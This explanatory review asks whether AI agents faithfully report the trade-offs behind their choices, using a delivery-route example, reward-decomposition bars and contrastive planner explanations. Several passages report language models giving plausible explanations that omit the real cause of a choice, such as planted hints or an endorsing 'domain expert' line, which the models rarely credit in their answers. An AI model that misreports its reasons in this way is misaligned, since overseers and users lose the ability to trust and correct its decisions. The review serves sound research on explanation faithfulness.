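# Checking whether AI agents faithfully report the trade-offs behind their decisions

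## What an agent claims when it explains a trade-off

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf, such as booking a flight, ordering a spare part or picking a van's route. Many of these choices involve a trade-off, in which the agent accepts a worse result on one attribute to get a better result on another. An attribute is any feature on which the options differ, such as travel time, price or risk. Many current agents run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text, so a user can ask an agent why it made a choice and get a fluent answer within seconds.

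That answer may not match what produced the decision. This matters because a firm that reads "I put safety first" will send the agent on jobs where safety counts. Researchers have developed several ways to check such statements, most of them recent and aimed at language models. Older work on planning software is a clearer case because the designers wrote the agent's goals down as numbers.

### The delivery example

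Suppose a delivery agent can choose between two routes for a parcel. Route A takes 40 minutes and has a 1% chance of losing the parcel. Route B takes 30 minutes and has a 3% chance. The agent takes Route A and reports, "I accepted a delay to cut the risk."

That sentence makes three claims that can be true or false separately. The first is that A is slower and safer than B. Anyone with the route data can check this, and an agent that misread the data would get it wrong. The second is that the difference in risk led the agent to choose A. The third is that, to the agent, cutting the risk by two percentage points is worth at least ten minutes. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wenshuo Wang (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that explain human choices. An account of which information a person used differs from an account of the person's preferences, and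 each needs its own evidence.

Route A takes ten minutes longer than route B and has two percentage points less risk, so the break-even rate is 5 minutes per point. Route A is worth the extra time if the agent would give up more than 5 minutes to remove a point of risk, and the agent should take B if it would give up less. If *r* is the agent's rate, each route's score is its minutes plus *r* times its risk in points, and the lower score is better. With *r* = 8, route A scores 40 + 8 = 48 and route B scores 30 + 24 = 54, so the agent should take A.

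If B's risk falls to 2% and nothing else changes, B's total becomes 30 + 16 = 46, while A's stays at 48. The agent should then switch to B if it reported its rate of 8 faithfully. (The two routes tie at 48 when B's risk is 2.25%.) Anyone who can rerun the agent with B's risk set to 2% can check whether it switches.

An agent that says only that it accepted a delay to reduce risk commits itself to less than this, because its statement implies only a rate above 5. An agent with a rate of 12 could truthfully say the same and would stay with A when B's risk falls to 2%, since A would still have the lower total, 52 against 54 for B. Staying with A would therefore contradict a stated rate of 8 but not the statement about accepting a delay. A harder test of that statement is to give both routes a 1% risk. The delay then no longer reduces risk, so an agent that still takes A did not need the risk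 difference to choose it.

The table shows four different agents as route B's risk falls. Route A always takes 40 minutes, has a 1% risk, and appears first in the list.

| B's risk | Rate of 8 (cost of A, B) | Rate of 12 (cost of A, B) | Always takes the safest route, the faster one in a tie | Always takes the first route listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | A (48, 54) | A (52, 66) | A | A |
| 2% | B (48, 46) | A (52, 54) | A | A |
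| 1.5% | B (48, 42) | B (52, 48) | A | A |
| 1% | B (48, 38) | B (52, 42) | B | A |

In the original situation, all four agents take A, and all four could give the same explanation. For the agent that always takes the safest route, the claim about the cause is true, but the agent has no exchange rate to report because it would accept any delay. For the agent that takes the first route listed, only the claim about the options is true.

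In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) looked for tipping points of this kind in language models acting as shoppers. They showed a model two matched products, added a sales line to one, and raised that product's price in steps until the model picked it only half the time. For GPT-4o, a line about a best-seller with over 10,000 customers offset a premium of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 item. Their results also show that a choice at a single setting reveals little about this tipping point. With six of the wordings they tried, the product with the sales line was chosen in at least 95% of trials at equal prices, but the premiums needed to offset those wordings ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Similarly, knowing that an agent always takes route A tells us little about its rate.

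### Other causes that end in the same sentence

Listing order is the rival cause with the most evidence. Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o took the first option in 56.3% of its trials, and in about 65% of those where the products differed little otherwise. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, took the first option in about 97% of trials. In *Advertising to Agents*, Haochuan Wang (2026) had agents choose between software tools with identical listings. Two small OpenAI models picked a tool about 72 percentage points more often when it came first, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite bias and picked the first tool only 21% of the time. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that product order affected the choices of 13 of 17 models when the products matched on other features. These models typically favoured the second product they viewed.

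Routes A and B differ, and a real difference can outweigh the order effect. For one of the small OpenAI models, the effect disappeared whenever one tool plainly did not cover the region or language the task needed. But the same model strongly favoured the second slot when the listings differed in a numeric limit and the weaker tool's listing included sales praise. Differences in minutes and percentages look more like the numeric-limit case. An agent whose rate is close to 5 is also nearly indifferent between A and B, so a small effect of list position can decide its choice.

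Telling an agent to ignore a factor does not reliably stop that factor from affecting its choice. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested a prompt that told buying agents not to let a product's position influence them and to explain which factors made the chosen product superior, but position still affected their choices.

Wording may also influence the choice. GPT-4o accepted a premium of about 22% for a product described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over one described with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", though the two descriptions give the same information. Llama-3.3-70B showed no such effect. If the route data listed A as "99% of parcels arrive" and B as "3% of parcels lost", an agent might choose A largely because of the phrasing and then cite the risk. That explanation would be partly right, so its inaccuracy would be harder to detect than if the agent had ignored the risk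 altogether.

Swapping the order of the routes and stating both risks in the same form would expose these causes. Averaging over both orders can mislead, though, because an agent that always takes the first option chooses A exactly half the time and so looks indifferent between the routes.

### Faithful and plausible

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 paper on natural language processing (NLP), *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation is plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision. "I accepted a delay to cut the risk" is highly plausible whichever of the four agents in the table gave it.

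Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could already see how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when people act on it as a record of the reasoning, as a judge might with a prediction of reoffending.

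There is some direct evidence that an explanation can become more plausible to people while becoming less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which models edited an input to change their own decision. Larger models did this more faithfully, meaning that their edits changed the decision more often. Guiding the models with rationales made the edits smaller and closer to human ideas of the relevant evidence, but less faithful.

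One way to measure faithfulness without asking people what they find convincing is to treat the explanation as a small decision procedure and compare its choices with the agent's. A stated rate such as "eight minutes per point" suits this test well because it picks a winner for any pair of routes, so a tester can apply it to a hundred pairs and count the matches. The weakness, which Jacovi and Goldberg make explicit, is the assumption that two systems making the same decisions must share the same reasoning. The top row of the table is a counterexample. More varied test cases reduce this problem but don't quite remove it. Using a single rate also assumes that time and risk affect the agent's choice independently. If the agent gives more weight to a lost parcel when it is already running late, no single rate describes its trade-off.

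Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. In the delivery example, suppose the agent reports a rate of 8 but its choices follow a rate of 7.5. If route A stays fixed, a reader using the reported rate would predict the wrong route only when B's risk is between 2.25% and about 2.33%. Calling the report unfaithful would be correct but useless, because the label wouldn't show how small the error is.

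### Why A rather than B

When an agent explains a trade-off, it answers the question "Why A rather than B?" Philosophers call such an answer a contrastive explanation. What happened (A) is the fact, and the alternative that did not happen (B) is the foil. Peter Lipton argued in *Making a Difference* that a good contrastive explanation cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. His running example is the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash rather than Oxford in 1979. An invitation from Monash explains this only if Oxford did not invite him too. Lewis's wish to be near good friends does not explain it, because he had good friends in both places.

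Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought this work to AI researchers. It concludes that people who ask "why" nearly always have an alternative (a "foil") in mind, even when they don't state it, and that the right answer depends on that alternative. For example, "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning.

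A third route for the delivery agent illustrates the same point. Route C takes 50 minutes and carries a 0.5% risk. At a rate of 8 its total is 54, so the agent still takes A. But its reason for choosing A over C is that it accepted some risk to save time, the reverse of what it reported about B. Both explanations are faithful, and together they narrow the range of possible rates more than either does alone, because preferring A to B requires a rate above 5 and preferring A to C requires a rate below 20.

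Lipton acknowledges that his account leaves open what an explanation requires when several differences between fact and foil work against each other. The differences between A and B always do, since lower risk favours A and the shorter trip favours B. Citing the risk alone therefore does not complete the explanation. The choice depends on the exchange rate between risk and trip length, which the agent's sentence leaves out.

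An agent's explanation of a trade-off is easy to confuse with a counterfactual explanation or a justification. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes contrastive explanations, which compare two outcomes, from counterfactual ones, which describe how changing the inputs would alter the outcome. The agent's sentence is contrastive, and lowering B's risk to 2% is a counterfactual test of it. Miller also distinguishes explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good without necessarily describing how anyone made it. The agent's sentence would still justify route A even if the agent had simply taken the top row of the list.

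### Where the report comes from

Some agents choose by explicit scores, and software can generate a report directly from those scores. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) does this for a mobile robot. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty.) The planner scores each route by a weighted sum of travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness, with fixed weights, and a template turns the differences between routes into a sentence. In one example, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because its expected number of collisions would be 0.4 higher. This implies that the planner weights one expected collision at least as heavily as 12.5 minutes of travel. Reward decomposition, which splits an agent's total reward into named parts, supports similar reports. Jacovi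 and Goldberg would still want someone to verify that the reported numbers determined the action.

Language models have no such table of weights to print. Many of them write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before an answer or action, and people often read it as a record of the decision. The evidence for that reading is mixed. Experiments in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) recovered the model's final answer from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning, and shifting that activity in a particular direction changed the answer. But writing out reasons can also affect the choice. In a housing experiment in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), between a fifth and more than a third of the choices changed when a rationale was requested before the answer. A delivery agent told to write out its reasons may therefore choose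 differently from the same agent without that instruction, and its reasons describe only the runs in which it was told to give them.

An after-the-fact explanation is the reason an agent gives when asked about a decision it has already made. It can conflict with the chain of thought from the same run. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) planted hints in multiple-choice questions for 12 models whose weights are public. A keyword count found acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking text and about 28.6% of the answer text. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the influence and suppress it. Answer text is usually shorter and tidier, which would by itself lower a keyword count. Either way, the customer can read one reason for a route while the log contains another.

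An agent can also describe its priorities in general terms, such as "I treat a point of loss risk as worth about eight minutes." It can do this before it has made any choices. The description may be right on average even if it is wrong about a particular delivery, so a single delivery can hardly refute it. Checking it requires estimating from many choices how much weight the agent gives to loss risk and to time.

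### False reports without deceit

Any of these sources can go wrong without an intention to mislead. If a stranger is given the route data, told that the agent took A, and asked why, they will write that the agent accepted a delay to cut the risk, even though they know nothing else about the agent. A language model explaining its own past choice can do the same, because it has the data and the choice in front of it and can easily construct the obvious reason from them.

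People also give false explanations for their choices. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites confabulation, the medical term for when patients with certain brain lesions sincerely give false reasons for what they did. It also cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who showed in 1977 that healthy people make up plausible reasons for preferring one item over another. The parallel with language models is loose, since there is no need to assume that a model believes its explanation.

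A report's fluency is a poor guide to whether it has this problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) collected 603 explanations from six leading models after telling them the correct answer to an authorship question. The model that named the relevant bias most fluently was also the most affected by it.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested whether models' explanations mention a known cause of their answers. The cause was an added sentence in which a "domain expert" endorsed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In three small models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models later explained their answers in a separate turn, at most 1.8% of explanations credited the expert in three of the four models tested, and 6.4% did in the fourth.

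Eftekharizadeh does not conclude from this evidence that the models had no access to the real cause, or that they hid it. A model writes its explanation in a further computation that starts from the answer it has already given. That computation may not involve whatever drove the choice, or it may use that information without naming it. Both cases can produce exactly the same text, so reading more transcripts will not distinguish them.

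## Reward decomposition: agents that score each goal separately

In reward decomposition, designers build an agent to keep a separate score for each of its goals and to choose by adding the scores up. The numbers that determine a choice can therefore also be used to explain it. These agents are a different kind from language models. The main early studies date from 2018 to 2023 and used small games and simulated driving.

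### From one score to several

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, or state. Many agents learn Q-values, written Q(*s*, *a*), which estimate the total future reward if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor slightly below 1. Once trained, the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

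An action's Q-value combines all the reward an agent expects into one number, which hides what that reward consists of. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone choosing between a path with four coins worth 1 point each and a path with a treasure chest worth 4 points at the end. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.52 for the coins and 3.26 for the chest. A reader can tell from these values that the drone will go for the coins, but not that it does so only because the coins come sooner.

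Designers often build a reward by adding up named parts. A delivery robot might lose points for delay, energy use, collisions and disturbance to people nearby. If R_c is the reward for part *c*, and Σ_c means "add up over all the parts", then

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a), and so Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

Here Q_c is the expected future reward from part *c* alone. If every Q_c assumes the same policy, Q-values split the same way rewards do, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The agent learns a Q_c for each part, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total.

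*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) uses these parts to explain choices. Its reward difference explanation lists the differences Δ_c = Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, b), where *a* is the action the agent prefers and *b* is an alternative. Positive differences are reasons for *a*, and negative ones are reasons for *b*. The list is a numerical contrastive explanation that is easy to draw as a bar chart.

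### Minimal sufficient explanations

Suppose the delivery robot takes a route that is ten minutes slower than the alternative but has a collision risk two percentage points lower. Its designers set a penalty of 1 point per minute of delay and 8 points per percentage point of collision risk. The slower route also uses more energy and disturbs fewer people. Compared with the alternative, it scores −10 on delay, −2 on energy, +16 on collision risk and +3 on disturbance, for a total of +7.

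Such a list becomes hard to read when there are many parts. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, therefore defined a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. It consists of a set of reasons for the action and a set of reasons against it:

1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. Call this total disadvantage *d*.
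2. The reasons for the action are the smallest set of parts whose differences add up to more than *d*. If several sets are equally small, take the one with the largest sum.
3. Add up the differences in that set, leaving out the smallest. Call the result *v*.
4. The reasons against the action are the smallest set of negative differences whose sizes add up to more than *v*. Ties again go to the larger total.

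In the example, *d* is 12. Collision risk is worth 16, so it is enough on its own. Leaving it out gives *v* = 0. Any single disadvantage exceeds that, and the tie is broken in favor of delay. The explanation is "collision risk, despite delay", which a template could turn into "I accepted a delay to cut the risk."

If the difference on collision risk were only 11, it would no longer outweigh the 12 points against the route, and the explanation would need more parts:

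| | Original example | Smaller risk difference |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | −10 | −10 |
| Energy | −2 | −2 |
| Collision risk | +16 | +11 |
| Disturbance | +3 | +3 |
| Total | +7 | +2 |
| Reasons for | Collision risk | Collision risk, disturbance |
| Reasons against | Delay | Delay, energy |

In practice, the explanations can be very short. Erwig and colleagues tested an agent that collects fruit on a grid where lightning can strike, and split its reward into nine parts. The explanation for moving right rather than up cited three fruits, together worth 0.22, which outweighed disadvantages of 0.20. Across all pairs of actions, one part was enough to explain the preference in the vast majority of cases.

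The robot's exchange rate, set by its reward function, is 8 minutes per percentage point. A reader can't calculate this rate from the bars alone, because their values, −10 and +16, already include the weights. The reader also needs the underlying quantities, which are ten minutes and two percentage points.

A sufficient reason may also be unnecessary. Suppose disturbance had been worth +13 in the original example. Disturbance and collision risk would then each be enough to outweigh the 12 points on the other side, and the explanation would name only collision risk because its difference, 16, is larger. But without the risk difference, the robot would still take the same route, by 13 points to 12. A user who read "because of the collision risk" and expected the choice to depend on it would be wrong. *Strategy Masking* (2025) describes agents that multiply each part by an adjustable weight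 before adding the parts up, so it is easy to set one part's weight to zero and see whether the choice changes. The remaining part-values are still based on the agent's old behaviour on later steps, so this tests the present choice and not how the agent would behave if it had never cared about that part.

### Part-values that match no single policy

Each Q_c is a forecast that depends on what the agent will do next. During training, the agent moves Q_c(s, a) towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a′), where r_c is the reward it has just received for part *c*, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and a′ is the next action. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three learning rules that differ only in which action they use for a′.

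| Learning rule | Next action assumed for part *c* | Policy that the part-values describe |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) | The best action for part *c* alone | A different policy for each part |
| Decomposed SARSA | The action taken in training, including random exploratory moves | The exploring policy used in training |
| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) | The action with the highest total over all parts | The policy the agent follows after training |

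*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced HRA to make learning easier, not to explain choices. Juozapaitis and colleagues show what goes wrong when its values are used as explanations. In a small grid world called Cliffworld, their HRA agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 points but kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended. Moving up would have ended the episode with the treasure, while moving right left both the gold and the treasure available. The gold value was therefore calculated as if the agent would collect gold next, and the treasure value as if it would take the treasure next. With one gold bar worth 10 points, and ignoring discounting, the two values for moving right would add up to about 25, compared with only 15 for moving up. The total was the same on every step, so the agent kept choosing to move right.

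SARSA has a milder fault. Its part-values belong to one policy, but that policy makes random moves to explore, and users normally switch exploration off after training. Exploring less during training doesn't solve this, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

The drQ rule is "off-policy", meaning it learns the values of one policy while the agent follows another. It finds the action with the highest total and updates every part as if the agent will take that action next. Other researchers had already used this update for teams of agents. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each Q_c converges to its correct value under the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rates shrink suitably. The proof covers agents that store their values in a table,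 but not agents with large state spaces, which use neural networks to estimate them.

Cliffworld is small enough to solve exactly, so the researchers could compare the learned part-values with the true ones. The neural-network versions of drQ and SARSA ended with almost no error, while HRA's error stayed large.

In a simulated moon landing, splitting the values also exposed faults that a single total would have hidden. Near the landing pad, the successful agents based their choices almost entirely on "shaping" rewards, and the penalty for crashing hardly mattered. Shaping rewards are small extra rewards that designers add to guide learning, for things like low speed. In the HRA agent, some parts that could only bring penalties had large positive values, which the researchers traced to the optimizer used in training.

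### Early tests with people

Three research teams then tested whether reward bars help people who are not AI specialists. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues recruited 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The agent played a simplified strategy game in which it had to attack one of four areas at each of 14 decision points. Participants predicted each attack, then saw what the agent did. A control group got no explanation. The other groups saw reward bars for six parts of the reward, saliency maps (images that highlight which inputs most affect the agent's scores), or both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

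Participants who saw both the reward bars and the saliency maps scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005), but those who saw only one of the displays did not. Comparing everyone who had seen the bars with everyone who had not showed a significant difference (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for saliency maps did not (p = 0.086). The results for predicting the agent's next move were much less clear. At one decision point, everyone who had only the reward bars guessed wrong. At three others, the group with both displays did worst and the control group did best.

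The agent's values for damage to friendly units were strongly negative even for many attacks on enemies, although the trained agent appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues call this "paranoia" and trace it to the SARSA training algorithm. Random exploratory moves had sometimes hit friendly units during training, and the values still included the penalties for those accidents. Only eight participants noticed the problem, and all eight had seen reward bars. The bars faithfully showed the values the agent used to choose its actions, but those values predicted outcomes poorly.

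*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) asked people to work out an agent's priorities, which is closer to the question of trade-offs. Participants judged, for example, whether a driving agent cared more about speed or about keeping to the right-hand lane. After screening, the highway study had 127 participants, and a second study, using the video game Pacman, had 159. Half the conditions included reward bars. Participants saw either randomly sampled situations or those where the choice of action mattered most, as picked by a method called HIGHLIGHTS.

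Bars improved accuracy in both studies (p < 0.02 for the highway and p < 0.001 for Pacman). HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and only when participants saw no bars. Small differences in priority remained hard to see. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People with bars and HIGHLIGHTS judged this agent's priorities correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars and random situations, and 18% to 26% without bars.

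These results have two weaknesses as evidence about faithfulness. First, Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, so the part-values don't necessarily describe what the agents would go on to do. Second, in the Pacman study, the researchers based the correct answers on the agents' actions and Q-values. The bars displayed those same Q-values, so part of the improvement may reflect only people's ability to read a bar chart. The highway study avoids this problem because its agents' reward settings were known in advance.

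Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, combined bars with a video of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. To make the video, they forced the agent to take its second-best action, let it continue normally for seven steps, and showed the result alongside what the agent really did. In the first study, each of 115 participants saw one type of explanation, and in the second, each of 49 participants saw all three. The table gives the share of correct judgements about priorities.

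| Display | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent, no explanation | 31% | not tested |
| Outcome videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination beat each single explanation in both studies (p < 0.001), and the difference between bars and videos was not significant. The second study always showed the combination last, so practice may have helped there, but the first study did not have this problem. In both studies, however, the combined display apparently included bars for both the chosen and rejected actions, while the bars-only display covered just the chosen action. Some of the gain may therefore come from comparing the two actions' bars and not from the videos.

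Participants' opinions were a bad guide to what helped them. In the second study, 53% ranked the combination last, although they did best with it. Septon and colleagues likewise found that bars improved accuracy on the highway without raising confidence or satisfaction.

User tests remain uncommon in this field. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 55 user studies among 238 works. In a more recent study, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people which of four goals a Ms. Pacman agent was pursuing. With a summary of the rewards the agent expected over its next 40 steps, participants answered correctly 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Their accuracy was close to chance for three goals and reached 50.5% for the fourth, losing a life quickly, which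 was the only goal with negative rewards. With videos of the agent in similar situations, they answered correctly 53% of the time. The reward summary did not split rewards into named parts, so the result is stronger evidence against raw reward forecasts than against labelled bars.

### What the bars guarantee

When an agent picks the action with the highest total, and the bars show the terms of that total, the bars are faithful in a strong sense. If the bar for collision risk shows 16 points, the agent added 16 points for it, so nobody has to infer that figure from the agent's behaviour. This holds even for HRA and SARSA agents. The bars show how the agent compared its options at that moment, but they leave three other questions open.

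The estimates may be wrong. An agent that adds 16 points for collision risk may have badly misjudged that risk, as the strategy-game agent did with damage to its friends.

Another is whether the labels mean what users take them to mean. In Septon and colleagues' Pacman study, the agent with equal weights on all parts pursued ordinary pills above everything else, although one pill earned far less than a ghost. It did so because the maze contains many pills. A large bar can thus reflect many small rewards, and a user may wrongly conclude from it that the agent values one pill more than one ghost. A part with a large bar can also have no effect on the choice. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) illustrates this with a part that adds a large, almost equal value to every action. Taking the difference between two actions cancels this part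 out, but a chart of the chosen action alone makes it look important. The labels come from whoever splits the reward. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model does this by rewriting the reward function's code.

The parts may also leave out something that matters. In the highway studies of Septon and of Amitai, every agent lost 3 points for a crash, but the three bars covered only speed, lane changes and the right-hand lane. If no part included the crash penalty, the penalty could not affect the agent's total. The agent then had reason to avoid crashes only because a crash ended the episode and all further reward. If one of the three parts did include the penalty, that part's label was incomplete. Someone looking at the bars would see neither problem.

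Some rewards have no natural split. *DriveZero* (2026), which trains a self-driving system, multiplies six driving-quality scores together so that a good score on one cannot make up for a serious failure on another. *DriveZero* had to choose a rule for dividing this product among the six scores. The resulting eight parts (the six scores plus one for serious events and one for reaching the goal) add up exactly to the total reward, but a different rule would give different bars for the same driving. The reward does not include running red lights, so no bar could show how much weight the system gives to avoiding it.

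### Later extensions

Several groups have added detail to the original bars. Towers and colleagues split the Q-value by time step instead of by goal. For the drone, the value of the coin path becomes 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 and that of the chest path becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26, which shows that the coins arrive earlier. The drone still chooses by the sum of these numbers, so the explanation remains directly linked to the choice. They also retrained existing agents for three Atari games to produce such forecasts, and the agents came close to their original performance.

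Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, combine the two kinds of split, so that a user can see how much of each part the agent expects at each future step. They tested this on a simulated taxi that can run out of fuel. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi planned to deliver its passenger directly, and with 9 units it planned to refuel first. The forecasts come from predictors trained separately from the values that choose the taxi's moves, so their accuracy needs its own check. Compared with exact calculations, the average errors were tiny, but the worst were large. For the probability of moving at a given step, the largest error averaged 0.28 for actions the taxi chose and 0.78 for actions it did not choose. An explanation of why the taxi went south rather than east depends on forecasts for both moves, so a rare large error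 could produce a false reason.

Reward bars also omit what the agent was reacting to. They might show that a robot slowed down because of collision risk without showing whether a person, a wall or a shadow raised the estimated risk. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) train an agent to pick out, for each part of the reward, a small set of features that is enough to predict that part. The training also minimizes overlap between the sets. In one version, the agent estimates each part's value from only the selected features, so the explanation lists the features the agent had available when it chose.

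### Why the method does not carry over directly to language models

Reward bars are faithful only if the agent chooses actions by the scores it reports, and many agents trained by reinforcement learning don't choose that way. In actor-critic methods, a learned component called the actor chooses actions, and another called the critic estimates how good they are. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the critic as a measuring instrument that helps to train the actor. *DriveZero* and *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) both give the critic a separate output for each part of the reward, to improve training. Bars drawn from such a critic would show an estimate of how good the action was, not the numbers used to select it.

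A language model is further from the original method, because it produces text by computing probabilities for the next word, not by adding up scores for each goal. Developers train many of these models partly with reinforcement learning, but the reward often comes from a separate reward model that gives each response a single score. The finished agent normally doesn't use that reward model when it picks a route.

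Some training uses a sum of named rewards. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) studies models that handle both images and text and earn separate rewards for, among other things, a correct answer and a correct format. It finds that training loses little by treating these rewards separately when they vary almost independently. This breakdown describes what training encouraged, but it doesn't establish why the model later made a particular choice, because a model can learn something other than what its rewards were meant to teach.

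Other recent work explains the reward model's scores. *RewardExplainer* (2026) makes minimal edits to a response that strengthen or weaken one feature, to learn which features raise the score. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) explains a high-scoring response by pointing to similar examples in the training data. It notes that several mixtures of examples can match the same response equally well, so the explanation may not be unique. A reward decomposition agent doesn't have this problem once its designers have fixed the parts, because it computes one set of part-values and acts on their sum.

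Designers can still get reward bars from a system that includes a language model if the model proposes routes and a separate program chooses among them by adding up each route's scores for the different goals. The bars then faithfully explain the program's choice, but not why the model proposed those routes and left out others. If the model also supplied the risk estimates, the bars don't explain those either.

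## Contrastive explanations: planners that show the option they rejected

Reward bars compare one next action with another. A person who sends a robot across a building usually cares about the whole trip, and the bars don't show which other trips were possible. A planner, which is a program that works out a full course of action before the agent moves, can also search for a different trip and show it beside the one it chose. Sukkerd and colleagues built a planner that does this for a robot with conflicting goals. Its reports, called contrastive explanations, are based directly on the numbers it uses to choose.

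### How the planner finds the rejected option

The robot has to reach a destination in an office building, and it can drive at full or half speed. At full speed it may hit obstacles, more often where they are dense. It also disturbs people when it passes through private or semi-private areas. The planner minimises the weighted sum described earlier, of travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness, and all the weights are positive. It works as follows:

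1. It finds the plan with the lowest cost and records that plan's expected travel time, collisions and intrusiveness.
2. It takes one goal, such as travel time, sets a target somewhat better than the chosen plan's value, and solves the problem again with that target as a requirement. In this second search it keeps the weights on the other goals but makes the weight on travel time small, since the requirement already secures the improvement.
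3. It repeats the search for each of the other goals. If no plan can do better on a goal, the robot reports that its plan is already the best possible there.
4. It fills in a sentence template for each alternative it has found.

In the template, the robot states how much it could improve some goals by following another plan, which it draws on a map, and how much that plan would worsen others. It then says it "decided not to do that" because the gain is not worth the loss. The robot gives travel time and collisions as plain numbers. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so the robot reports how many places it would pass through without intruding and how many with some intrusion.

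The second search prevents a robot from making its plan look good by comparing it with a terrible one. Suppose another plan met the target, was at least as good as the alternative on every goal and was better on one. Because every weight is positive, that plan would have a better weighted total, and the search would have returned it instead. The alternatives are therefore "Pareto-optimal", meaning that no other plan improves on them in one respect without being worse in another.

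### Why the sentence matches the decision

The chosen plan has the lowest weighted total of time and collisions of all possible plans. If an alternative saves time but adds collisions, the weighted time saved therefore can't exceed the weighted collisions added. "Not worth it" states exactly that inequality, with the same weights the planner used to choose the plan.

Each rejected plan limits what the robot's exchange rate between collisions and time could be, as with the delivery agent's three routes. Rejecting the shorter plan in the earlier example means the robot counts a collision as equal to at least 12.5 extra minutes. If it also rejected a plan with 0.2 fewer collisions that took 6 minutes longer, it counts a collision as equal to at most 30 extra minutes, though printing the weights would be a simpler way to show the exchange rate.

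This guarantee holds only if the planner finds the optimal plan. Planners for large problems often stop at a good plan, so a better alternative may exist. The guarantee also covers only the criteria that favored the chosen plan, not how the planner searched. "I decided not to do that" suggests that the robot considered and rejected the faster route, but the program computes the alternative after choosing a plan. This makes no difference to someone who wants to predict what the robot will do next.

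### Do people judge the robot better?

Sukkerd and colleagues recruited 106 people online and kept the 99 who passed comprehension checks. Each person received priorities expressed as prices, such as $1 per second of travel time. They then judged whether each of three delivery plans was the best available by those prices. The robot had planned with the same priorities in half of the scenarios and with different ones in the rest. Everyone saw the plan on a map with its time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty also saw the contrastive explanations, with one to three alternatives per plan.

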